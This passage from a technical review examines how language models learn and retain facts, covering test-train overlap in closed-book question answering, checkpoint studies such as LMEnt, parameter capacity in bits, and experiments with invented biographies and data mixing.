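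That head start could come from hidden knowledge, or the models could have learned the answers during fine-tuning. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) found that 63.6% of the test questions in Natural Questions have an answer that also occurs in the training set. In a sample of 1,000 test questions, 32.5% were paraphrases of a training question with the same answer. For example, the test set contains "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and the training set contains "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

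They then compared fine-tuned models with a program that finds the most similar training question and returns its answer. The program has no other source of answers. These are the scores on Natural Questions:

| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion, with extra training on Wikipedia | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, about 400 million | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
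| Lookup program | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The lookup program scores 26.7%, slightly more than the smallest T5's 25.9%, so a model could reach that score without any facts from before fine-tuning. If the sample is representative, BART gets about 22 of its 26.5 points from repeated questions. On questions with no overlap it scores 0.8%, close to the 0.64% that the smallest GPT-3 scored with no examples. The 11-billion-parameter T5 scores about 12 times as high as BART on those questions, but only 1.4 times as high on the full set.

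Roberts and colleagues report that accuracy usually levelled off after a few hundred of the 20,000 fine-tuning steps. This does not show that the models needed only to learn the format, because they also had ample opportunity to memorise the training questions. Each step processed 196,608 tokens. At roughly 20 tokens per question and answer, a few hundred steps would cover the 79,000 training questions dozens of times.

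The overlap doesn't prove that small models know nothing. Lewis and colleagues did not break down the scores of the smallest T5, so the case against that model depends on its similarity to BART. Questions with no overlap are also harder than average, because common answers such as countries and famous people tend to appear in the training set. Fine-tuning may also bias a model towards answers it has just seen. On WebQuestions, Wang and colleagues found that 88.5% of BART's answers matched a training answer, although only 59.3% of the correct answers did. T5's scores are therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge in small models, and BART's 0.8% is only moderate evidence against it.

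Few-shot prompts largely avoid the problem, because 64 examples picked at random from the training questions have less than a one in a thousand chance of including a paraphrase of a given test question. So GPT-3's rise from 14.6% to 29.9% can't come from copying answers from the prompt, though some test questions may have been in its original training text.

### A small model that scores 11% on SQuAD

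In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 135 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens. It scored 11.2% on SQuAD without the passages, which seems to contradict the near-zero scores of other small models. The score is surprisingly high, since some SQuAD questions make no sense without their passage.

Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the training questions of each benchmark before testing it. They also report "accuracy" rather than exact match or F1, which leaves the scoring rule unclear. The 11.2% is therefore not comparable to the zero-shot scores of GPT-3 or the nanochat models.

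The 135-million-parameter model's 11.2% is also hard to reconcile with other fine-tuned results. BART, with about three times as many parameters, scored 1.5% on SQuAD when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it without passages. Extra training on all the passages raised that only to 1.8%. Repeated questions can't explain the difference, because only about 1% of SQuAD's test questions have a paraphrase in the training set. Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's passages, made up almost 90% of the smaller model's training text, which may have helped, but BART gained little from training on the passages themselves. A looser scoring rule could also explain the difference. The 11.2% remains an outlier until someone repeats the test with exact match.

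As a control, the same experiment includes a twin of each standard model, with the same design and amount of training but with placeholders such as PERSON184 instead of names in its training text. After the same fine-tuning, the twins scored between 0.4% and 1.9% on SQuAD without passages. Their training text lacked most of the facts, so missing knowledge is the obvious explanation.

The control isn't perfect, because the fine-tuning answers also contained placeholders, and a twin may be unable to write a real name that isn't in the question. Another result suggests that this wasn't the main problem. When Cohen and colleagues continued training a standard model on text with placeholders, its average score on SQuAD and a set of fill-in-the-blank facts fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%.

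### Which remedies add knowledge

If a base model has stored the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, changing the prompt may be enough to retrieve it. The prompt can include solved examples showing that a band's name is a sufficient answer, and the tester can discard everything after the first line. The prompt can also be an unfinished sentence, such as "The band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club was". A longer list of accepted answers, or a judge, can allow "The Gallagher brothers' band" to count as correct. None of these changes can supply the fact to a model that never stored it.

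Reasoning before answering can help retrieval, at least in models trained to do it. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, it recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that such models couldn't recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't stored. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes the benefit partly to the extra computation and partly to related facts that the model recalls while reasoning. It also finds that inventing false facts during reasoning makes the final answer less accurate, which could be a serious drawback for a small model with few facts to recall. Asking for reasoning may not add much if a model already reasons by default. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to "think step-by-step" raised its scores by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions.

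Fine-tuning on questions and answers teaches a model the form of a reply, but it can also add facts. Huber and colleagues collected about 130 million question-answer pairs from the web for this kind of training. If one of those pairs mentions Oasis and the Boardwalk, a correct answer after fine-tuning doesn't show that the model had learned the fact beforehand.

Further training on factual text can add knowledge to a model. Roberts and colleagues trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 for another 100,000 steps on Wikipedia sentences with names and dates blanked out, then fine-tuned it as before. Its score rose from 42.3% to 51.0% on TriviaQA and from 32.6% to 34.8% on Natural Questions. Some of that gain may come from the model getting better at recalling facts it already had, since filling in the blanks also gives it practice in producing names. Supplying a passage about Oasis would let a model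 that can read it answer the question, but the model would not retain the fact once the passage was removed.

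## How scores change during training

Checkpoints of one model share the same size, design and training text, so a rise in closed-book score from one checkpoint to the next must come from further training.

### Models trained on labelled Wikipedia

Gottesman and colleagues built LMEnt to find out which facts had appeared in a model's training data by each training step. They trained 12 models on English Wikipedia, with a separate run for each combination of size (170 million, 600 million or 1 billion parameters) and number of passes through the text (one, two, four or six).

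The researchers also split the articles into 10.5 million chunks and labelled the people, places and things mentioned in each one. The labels distinguish Buffalo the city from Buffalo the football team, and they cover indirect phrases such as "the team", which a text search for the name would miss. The researchers could therefore count the chunks that mention both the subject and the answer of any PopQA question. They posed the questions as unfinished sentences.

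The table compares the best LMEnt result with results for other small models, including OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. All scores are percentages.

| Model | All PopQA questions | Subject and answer often occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Best LMEnt model | 7.4 | 66 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 8.7 | 67 |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 10.4 | 66 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 13.9 | 74 |
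| SmolLM, 1.7 billion | 14.9 | 73 |

The model with an overall score of 7.4% correctly completes two-thirds of the sentences about frequent pairs. Its overall score is low because PopQA includes many obscure subjects. Models with higher overall scores do better mainly because they answer more questions about rare facts correctly.

Larger LMEnt models did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 chunks of the training text, but size made little difference for rarer facts. All the models had the same training text, so the larger ones' advantage did not come from having more facts in their training data.

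### The same models on ordinary questions

The LMEnt models do much worse on standard question sets. Each cell below gives the score on TriviaQA, then the score on Natural Questions.

| Parameters | 1 pass (3.6 billion tokens) | 2 passes (7.2 billion) | 4 passes (14.4 billion) | 6 passes (21.6 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.7 |
| 600 million | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 2.0 | 1.6 / 1.0 | 4.5 / 2.9 |
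| 1 billion | 0.6 / 1.9 | 4.7 / 1.8 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 2.5 / 3.1 |

The zeros for the 170-million-parameter model after four passes probably reflect a failed run or a faulty test. That model also scored 24% on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, while the other three models of its size scored 63–71%. The remaining scores are erratic too, so only the broad pattern can be trusted. For example, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 4.7% on TriviaQA after two passes but 0.8% after four. The smallest model scored at most 1% on either set after six passes. The 600-million-parameter model scored 0.1% after one pass and needed several to reach 4.5% on TriviaQA.

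The best LMEnt model nearly matches the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia on PopQA, but no LMEnt model exceeds 4.7% on TriviaQA, where that Pythia model scores 25.0%. TriviaQA probably includes some facts that the LMEnt models never learned, but the question format also seems to matter. On SQuAD with the passages supplied, the best LMEnt model scores 11.9%, while even the 160-million-parameter Pythia scores 17.6%. Encyclopaedia articles rarely contain a question followed by its answer, so a model trained only on them gets little practice at answering questions.

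Models have far less trouble with unfinished sentences. In another experiment, Gottesman and colleagues put a false statement in the prompt, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", and checked whether the 1-billion-parameter model would continue with "Rome". After only 10,000 steps, or about 330 million tokens, it gave the supplied answer 58–78% of the time. Copying from the previous sentence is much easier than recalling a fact, but the result shows that the model could already put an answer where the sentence needed one. Low PopQA scores early in LMEnt's training are therefore more likely than low TriviaQA scores to reflect missing knowledge.

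### More training, more parameters or a different balance

Results for other models in the same appendix help separate the effect of training length from the effect of model size. The table below includes OLMo early in training, at step 20,000, and after training finished.

| Model | Tokens | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 300 billion | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 300 billion | 10.4 | 5.8 |
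| Pythia, 1 billion | 300 billion | 18.8 | 7.7 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 300 billion | 25.0 | 9.8 |
| OLMo, 1 billion, step 20,000 | 84 billion | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| OLMo, 1 billion, finished | trillions | 32.4 | 12.3 |

**More training at a fixed size.** OLMo's TriviaQA score almost quadrupled between step 20,000 (84 billion tokens) and the end of training, and its Natural Questions score more than doubled. Its number of parameters did not change, so the low scores at step 20,000 were not the highest that a model of its size could reach.

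The four Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order. The largest has about nine times the parameters of the smallest and scores six times as high on TriviaQA. The score rises steadily with model size, with no sudden jump from zero.

Biderman and colleagues also tested Pythia on TriviaQA at successive checkpoints, using prompts with four solved examples and scoring answers by exact match. Scores rose during training mainly in the larger models, while models with fewer than 1 billion parameters gained little. Extra training and extra parameters thus seem to reinforce each other, as they do in the LMEnt results.

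With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can use a larger model only by training it on less text. In LMEnt, six passes over the data with a 170-million-parameter model take about as much compute as one pass with a 1-billion-parameter model, and the larger model scores higher on both TriviaQA (0.6% against 0.4%) and Natural Questions (1.9% against 0.7%). But with about four times as much compute, the 600-million-parameter model after six passes scores higher than the 1-billion-parameter model after four. Both comparisons are weak evidence because the scores are so erratic.

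A much larger experiment gave results consistent with the low-budget comparison. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets. At each budget they varied the balance between parameters and training tokens, then fitted a curve to find the model size with the lowest loss on the correct answers. This loss falls as the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability, so it can improve long before the exact-match score rises above zero.

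For questions about knowledge, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the best balance had more parameters and fewer training tokens than the usual recipe for general text. The difference was greatest at low compute budgets. For computer code, the best balance had fewer parameters and more tokens. The usual recipe came from an earlier project, Meta's Llama 3, so the size of the gap between it and the best balance for knowledge is less certain than the contrast between knowledge and code.

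Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues checked whether the difference between knowledge and code was due only to how much of each kind of text the models were trained on. At the smallest budget, they varied the share of knowledge-rich text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to 84%. Increasing either share moved the best balance towards larger models, but at equal shares knowledge still needed more parameters than code. They suggest that facts are harder to compress. A rule of grammar or programming applies to many sentences or programs, whereas knowing one singer's birthplace is little help in predicting another's.

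This makes parameters especially valuable for closed-book answering when compute is limited, but the evidence is about loss rather than correct answers. A comparison of test formats found that the two measures can diverge during training.

### Generated answers and multiple choice

In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) followed eight models, including three sizes of Pythia, two of OLMo and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, from about 20 billion training tokens to as many as 4 trillion. They gave each checkpoint the TriviaQA questions without examples and tested it in three ways: the model generated an answer, chose the most probable of four options, or was scored only on the probability it gave the correct answer.

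TriviaQA doesn't come with wrong answer options, so the researchers had to create them. For a question about the first European country to abolish capital punishment, where the accepted answer is "Norway", one version used answers to other questions ("Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6") as the wrong options. For a harder version, another language model wrote plausible ones ("Germany", "Italy" and "Poland").

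Multiple-choice scores rose and fell with scores for generated answers. Within each model, the correlation between the two across checkpoints averaged 0.87 when the wrong options were plausible and 0.86 when they were random, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The averaged curves also changed at similar points in training. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, however, multiple-choice scores rose early and generated answers improved later.

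The TriviaQA result does not show that multiple-choice and generated scores start to rise at the same point in training. Suppose a model's multiple-choice scores at five checkpoints were 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, while its generated scores were 0, 0, 5, 12 and 25%. The correlation would be 0.93, even though only the multiple-choice score rose between the first two checkpoints. The published curves are also averaged over models and rescaled to a common range, so they do not show how far each score was from zero. By the earliest checkpoints, the models had already processed almost as much text as was used in the longest LMEnt run.

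Random alternatives tracked the performance of smaller models better, while plausible ones worked better for larger models. Hangya and colleagues suggest that weaker models tend to give unrelated answers, while stronger ones tend to give answers that are wrong but close. If so, some early progress consists of learning to answer with a country when the question asks for one, and exact match does not measure that progress.

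The probability of the correct answer was the least reliable measure. On TriviaQA it fell as generated answers improved, with an average correlation of −0.58, and Hangya and colleagues leave the reason open. Models may have become more confident overall, including in their wrong answers, which would lower the probability of the correct answer on those questions. A lower loss on the correct answer therefore does not guarantee a higher exact-match score, so the finding that larger models have an advantage on knowledge still needs to be tested with generated answers.

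### How scores rise with encounters

Longer training matters partly because it exposes the model to each fact more often. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters, trained on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They counted one exposure to a fact each time its subject and answer appeared in the same sentence. To test a fact such as Uganda's capital, they wrote one statement for each possible answer and recorded which statement the model gave the highest probability.

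They described the results with a curve. Using their fitted values, the chance of choosing the right answer is

share correct = 1 − 0.88 ÷ (1 + encounters)^α

where a higher α means that the model gains more from each encounter. The estimates ranged from 0.084 for a 209-million-parameter model with the design of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, to 0.120 for a 360-million-parameter model with the design of Meta's Llama. The formula gives these percentages for the two models:

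| Encounters | 209 million, α = 0.084 | 360 million, α = 0.120 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 17 | 19 |
| 10 | 28 | 34 |
| 100 | 40 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 62 |

The 12% at zero encounters allows for lucky guesses, help from related facts and mentions that the count missed. The curve has no threshold. For example, doubling the encounters from 10 to 20 raises the larger model's score from 34% to 39%. But the formula fits very common facts poorly. The two models scored 83% and 85% on facts that appeared at least 1,024 times, far above what the formula gives for 1,000 encounters.

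Christoph and colleagues repeated the test at 42 checkpoints, counting only the times the model had seen each fact by that point. Accuracy on facts seen a given number of times levelled off fairly early in training. For facts seen ten times, for example, accuracy was about the same in the middle of training as at the end. After the initial period of learning the language, the overall score rose mostly because the model had seen more facts more often.

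In *From Data to Knowledge*, larger models did better on rare facts but not consistently on the most common ones, whereas larger LMEnt models gained on common facts and hardly at all on rare ones. Differences between the tests probably explain much of this disagreement. The models in *From Data to Knowledge* chose among given answers, which is easier than producing one, and even the small models scored 79–89% on the most common facts, which left little room for improvement. The LMEnt models had to produce answers, and rare facts were so hard to produce that a modest gain in knowledge may not have changed the output. If so, each test would show the benefit of size only where scores were neither very high nor very low.

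When a test uses well-known facts, further training can also seem to stop helping early. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo on 1,197 facts in 12 languages, with prompts such as "Where is France's capital located? The answer is:". They counted an output as correct if it contained the right answer. In English, accuracy reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and barely rose over the next 1.5 trillion. Scores in Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off much earlier, typically before step 2,000, while those in French, Spanish and Catalan continued to improve.

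Liu and colleagues conclude that factual recall improves little with further training. This holds for their English questions, but the smaller OLMo in the table above made most of its TriviaQA gains after 84 billion tokens. When scores level off depends on how many of the questions are about facts that appear early and often in the training data.

In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) grouped multiple-choice questions by how much the probability of the question and its answer varied between models trained on web pages from different years. The steadier and more variable questions had about the same scores early in training, but by the end the more variable ones were ahead by 7.3 points on a scale where guessing scores zero. The gap shrank to 1.4 points after the researchers adjusted for several measures of difficulty, so the evidence that variability has an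 effect separate from difficulty is modest.

### Facts learned and lost

A model can forget some facts even as its average score rises. Gottesman and colleagues tested the 1-billion-parameter LMEnt model on PopQA every 20,000 steps. They counted a fact as learned if the model went from answering no questions about it correctly at one test to answering at least one correctly at the next, and as forgotten if it went from at least one to none. The model learned and forgot facts throughout training. It learned 8% of the facts that appeared in only 1 to 10 chunks, and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared in more than 1,000.

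The model learned and forgot frequent facts more often than rare ones. It can only forget what it has learned, and it had learned many more of the frequent facts, so this does not mean that repetition makes a fact easier to forget. The way the text names things may also affect whether the model answers correctly. Among facts found in more than 1,000 chunks, those that the model answered correctly appeared more often with both names spelled out, rather than with a pronoun or a phrase such as "the 47th president".

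When a model stops answering a question correctly, the fact may still be in its parameters, since a small change in probabilities can move the right answer from first place to second. Some facts switched between correct and incorrect several times. These were the easiest to override with a false statement in the prompt, which suggests the model had learned them only weakly. Testing a single checkpoint can therefore give a misleading result for an individual fact, even when the overall score is stable.

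*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) added new facts to the training text of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo at different stages and estimated how fast the gain from those facts faded. Higher numbers mean faster loss. The estimates were 0.19–0.26 for a checkpoint at 494 billion tokens and 0.15–0.24 for one at 1.5 trillion, so longer training improved retention only slightly, if at all. At 168 billion tokens, the model's behaviour was mostly too unstable to give a usable estimate.

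In experiments with invented biographies, models go through a plateau before they begin to recall individual facts. Training on natural text would blur this plateau in the average score, because models build up exposure to different facts at different times and later forget some of them.

### Why a threshold in steps can mislead

LMEnt learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest. The learning rate controls how far each step changes the parameters. It rose for the first 1,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. Gottesman and colleagues conclude from this that learning did not follow the learning rate.

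The low learning rate may also have helped, however. Large updates can disturb facts that the model has already stored, so smaller ones make those facts more likely to last until the next test. By then the model had also been trained on most facts more times, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations. Recency alone seems less likely to explain the late gains. Biderman and colleagues found that the passages the 12-billion-parameter Pythia could reproduce word for word were spread evenly through the training text, with no cluster at the end.

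An intermediate checkpoint is not equivalent to a finished model trained on the same number of tokens. OLMo scored 8.5% on TriviaQA at 84 billion tokens, when its learning rate had barely begun to fall. A run planned to end at that point might have scored higher. LMEnt would allow a direct test, because its one-pass models finish training at a point where its longer runs still have a high learning rate.

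The learning rate schedule also complicates comparisons between model sizes. Pythia's smallest model had a peak learning rate of 0.001, about eight times that of the largest. Models of all sizes processed the same text at a given step but updated their parameters at different rates.

The same step number can represent different amounts of training, even in models with the same name. Step 20,000 corresponds to 84 billion tokens in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo that Gottesman and colleagues used, but to 41 billion in the later version that Hangya and colleagues tested. Thresholds that are far apart in steps can also be closer in tokens. In Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to depend on how often the relevant terms appeared in the training text only after step 65,000 (136 billion tokens). In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, a similar link was weak at step 10,000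 (41 billion tokens) and strong by step 30,000 (125 billion tokens).

When a model trains on the same corpus more than once, later passes repeat the same facts without adding new ones. A fact found in 20 chunks of LMEnt's corpus will have appeared 120 times after six passes. If a score starts to rise in the fourth pass, the rise may depend on how many times the model has seen the facts, and the same number of steps on fresh text could give a different result.

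A few repetitions seem to be harmless. Pythia's developers trained one set of models for about one and a half passes through a corpus from which they had removed near-duplicates, and saw no sign that the second pass lowered benchmark scores. Many repetitions can do damage, at least when a model is trained on a narrow set of documents. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) gave an already trained 1-billion-parameter Llama model 100 further passes over a set of documents about particular subjects. The model's recall of the facts peaked between the third and fifth passes and then collapsed, while its predictions of the text kept improving before levelling off. The study updated only a small set of added parameters, so ordinary training may not fail in the same way. In that run, testing the model after the fourth pass would have suggested that it could learn the facts,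 and testing it after the fiftieth would have suggested that it couldn't.

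## Training models on invented facts

In ordinary training text, the facts that appear most often also tend to be simpler and to appear in more kinds of sentence. Researchers studying released models therefore can't easily tell whether a model recalls a fact because it was repeated often or because it was easy to learn. They can avoid this problem by training models on invented facts, which lets them vary the number of facts, how often each one appears or the size of the model while holding the other two fixed.

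Most of these experiments follow a design by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and city of work. A program turned each profile into a biography of six sentences, such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", choosing from about 50 templates per attribute. The attributes are chosen independently at random, except for the city of work, which depends on the employer. With hundreds of possible employers, a model is unlikely to name Anya's correctly unless it has learned it from her biography.

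### How many facts a model can hold

In a later part of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits of information a model can store. Recording a choice between two equally likely options takes one bit, and recording a choice among n such options takes log₂ n bits. The bits for one invented person's attributes add up as follows.

| Attribute | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
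| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Subject of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Whole person | | 47.59 |

The city of work adds nothing, because it follows from the employer.

Models often know an attribute partially, so the calculation uses the model's loss, here −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct text:

bits learned = people × [(log₂ 160,000,000 − loss on the name) + (47.6 − loss on the attributes)]

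The first term measures how much the model knows about which of the 160 million possible names belong to someone. The second term is zero for a model that spreads its probability evenly over all the options. A model that has narrowed a birth city from 200 options to two scores 6.64 of the 7.64 bits, although it would still name the wrong city half the time. Dividing the total by the number of parameters gives bits per parameter.

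Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, models filled to capacity stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models with slightly more capacity than the facts required learned nearly all of them. With 100 exposures per fact, the maximum was about 1 bit per parameter. Each exposure normally used a fresh mix of templates, so the wording varied.

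At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 561 million parameters, the size of the smallest nanochat models, could hold

561,000,000 × 2 ≈ 1.1 billion bits

At 50 bits per fact, that capacity would hold about 22 million facts, or 11 million at the rate for 100 exposures. Fifty bits is a generous estimate, because all the attributes of an invented person together take less. The roughly 2,390 supported Natural Questions, on which those nanochat models scored 0.3–0.4%, would need about 120,000 bits, or 0.01% of the space, so a lack of storage space alone need not explain a near-zero score.

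The 22 million is an upper limit. A model trained on web pages also uses its parameters for grammar, style and everything else that helps it predict text. Most facts in its training text also appear far fewer than 100 times.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested how other text affects capacity by adding seven tokens of junk for every useful one. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models' capacity for those facts fell 20-fold, to roughly 0.05 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 561-million-parameter model would hold about 560,000 facts of 50 bits each. Even with 1,000 exposures, capacity was 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no junk. But when a special token marked the start of each useful passage, much as a web address might, the 20-fold loss shrank to twofold. The models therefore had room for many more of the useful facts, but without the marker that room was taken up by something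 else.

Other methods give somewhat different capacities. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter for random sequences of tokens. Capacity also depends on the precision of the parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding trained parameters to 8 bits each lost almost no capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that training in a 4-bit format slows the learning of rare facts.

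Converting bits into real-world facts is much less certain. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in a 7-billion-parameter model, but they did not measure this. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a calculation by Lu and colleagues that memorising all the facts in Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes. The two estimates cover different bodies of facts, but their parameter counts differ about 140-fold, so either could be far off.

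### Stored facts that questions can't retrieve

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on all 100,000 biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. The fine-tuning taught the models how to answer questions without giving them any facts about the people in the test, so it avoided the overlap that inflates fine-tuned scores on Natural Questions.

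When each person had a single biography with the sentences in a fixed order, the models predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy while reading the biographies, but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. More than half of these answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. Training a model with 682 million parameters for 1,350 passes did not solve the problem, but varying the text of the biographies did.

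| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| One, in the same order for everyone | 9.7 |
| One, in a random order | 4.4 |
| Five wordings, in the same order | 41 |
| One wording, in five orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6 |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each attribute from the model's internal activations at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the employer classifier was about 2% accurate until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to almost 100%. The model had in effect learned that someone with this birth date, birth city, university and subject works at Meta. A question that gives only Anya's name leaves out the details the model relies on. With five shuffled wordings per person, the classifiers could predict nearly all the attributes as soon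 as the person's name appeared.

The same problem may explain why BART could fill in blanks in its training passages but rarely answer questions about them. It is also a reason to include the preceding text when testing whether a model has stored a fact, as Calderon and colleagues did. Facts that appear only once or twice on the web are at a disadvantage because they get few exposures and little variety.

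The models did much better if they saw questions during their main training. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half the people in that training, the models correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with one biography per person.

Presenting facts in a greater variety of contexts can slow learning at first. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained tiny models on 100 artificial facts, each appearing in one to nine of ten possible contexts. Facts that appeared in more contexts took longer to learn, even when the test used the same contexts as training. But with very little variety, some models never learned to recall the facts in new contexts, however long they trained. When training was short, a medium amount of variety worked best.

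Different forms of the same fact can also compete for capacity in a small model. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) trained 35-million-parameter models on 15,000 invented people, with every fact appearing both in a biography and as a question and answer. The models answered nearly all the questions but got only 18.8% of the facts right in the biographies, so success in one format is poor evidence that a model this small will succeed in another.

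### A plateau before individual facts

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tracked how models learned invented biographies during training and found three stages. The main model had 44 million parameters, not counting its embeddings. For each person, 20 templates per attribute were used in training and five others were kept for testing, so the model could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

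1. **General statistics.** The model quickly learns what kind of answer fits each sentence and how common each answer is. It completes "is a native of" with a city, but the city has nothing to do with the person.
2. **Plateau.** The loss stops falling at the level of an ideal model that knows these statistics and nothing about any individual. Accuracy is close to zero, since guessing would give the right birthplace once in 800 tries and the right employer once in 500.
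3. **Individual facts.** The model begins to link names to attributes, and accuracy climbs.

During the plateau, the model develops the ability to look facts up, mainly through attention, the mechanism that lets it use earlier tokens when predicting the next one. In a trained model, early attention layers combine the parts of a name, later layers use the name to look up what the model has stored about the person, and the last attention layer selects the attribute the sentence needs. Until that last step works, training can't easily link a wrong birthplace to the name, so it spreads the corrections over irrelevant words.

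Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by saving a model at several points in its training, then training a new model from scratch while forcing it to use the saved model's attention patterns. The new model had no plateau when it used patterns saved after the original plateau. It learned more slowly with patterns from the first 500 to 1,000 steps than with patterns from an untrained model. Those early patterns gave little weight to names, probably because the saved model was still learning which answers fit phrases such as "born in".

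The length of the plateau grows almost in proportion to the number of people. Doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears but nearly doubles the plateau, so each person has to appear about the same number of times before the plateau ends. The plateau is shorter when some people appear more often than others, because the model can build its lookup mechanism on the people who appear most often. Those people largely determine when the plateau ends, while the least common determine how long the model takes to learn everyone. Training on a small group first and the whole population later kept the plateau short, sped up learning afterwards, and raised the final amount of knowledge.

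The same stages appeared in models with 44, 163 and 400 million parameters, and the length of the plateau depended more on the data than on model size. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that some abilities seem to emerge with size because developers also train larger models for longer. That could apply to the nanochat comparison, where size and training length probably rose together.

A model can keep learning while its accuracy stays flat. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found the same plateau in Pythia models, however many rewordings of each biography they trained on. By that stage, the models had learned the wording of the templates and were only starting to learn the names. A model with a near-zero score may therefore be close to recalling facts or may have barely begun to learn.

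After the plateau, a model also starts to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in its training data. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the original people within a few hundred steps. Its attention patterns barely changed, so the fine-tuning probably damaged the stored facts rather than the mechanism for retrieving them.

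### Mixing biographies with web text

Zucchet and colleagues trained their models only on biographies. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies with ordinary web pages, mostly from FineWeb-Edu. They trained models of Pythia's design, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the mixing ratio, the share of biographies in the training text. To test recall, they gave the model an unfinished sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" and required an exact match. The models had completed many such sentences in training, so an unfamiliar answer format can't explain their failures.

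In the first experiment, models with up to 410 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 320,000 people. At each share of biographies from 10% to 40% of the text, accuracy stayed near zero in the smaller models and then jumped above 60% once the model passed a certain size. That size was smaller when the share was larger.

Raising the share of biographies in the training text, with model size fixed, gave a similar jump. A 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10–25% of its text, and improved steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, scored near zero when the share was 30% or less and about 80% when it was 40%. The jumps also appeared in the loss on biographies, so all-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain them.

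Gu, Lyu and colleagues checked whether the failing models needed more training. At a ratio of 20%, they trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, on 512 billion tokens. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, and accuracy was still near zero. The 410-million-parameter model also stayed near zero after about 200 exposures per biography. They also measured how many steps the smaller model needed to reach 40% accuracy. At high ratios, halving the ratio roughly doubled the number of steps. At ratios below about 40%, the number grew much faster, and at 25% it was more than twice what even an exponential curve predicted.

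Storage space doesn't seem to be the limit here either. The attributes of 320,000 people take up about 15 million bits, at about 48 bits per person. A 70-million-parameter model can store 140 million bits, at 2 bits per parameter.

### Why a small model may ignore facts it could store

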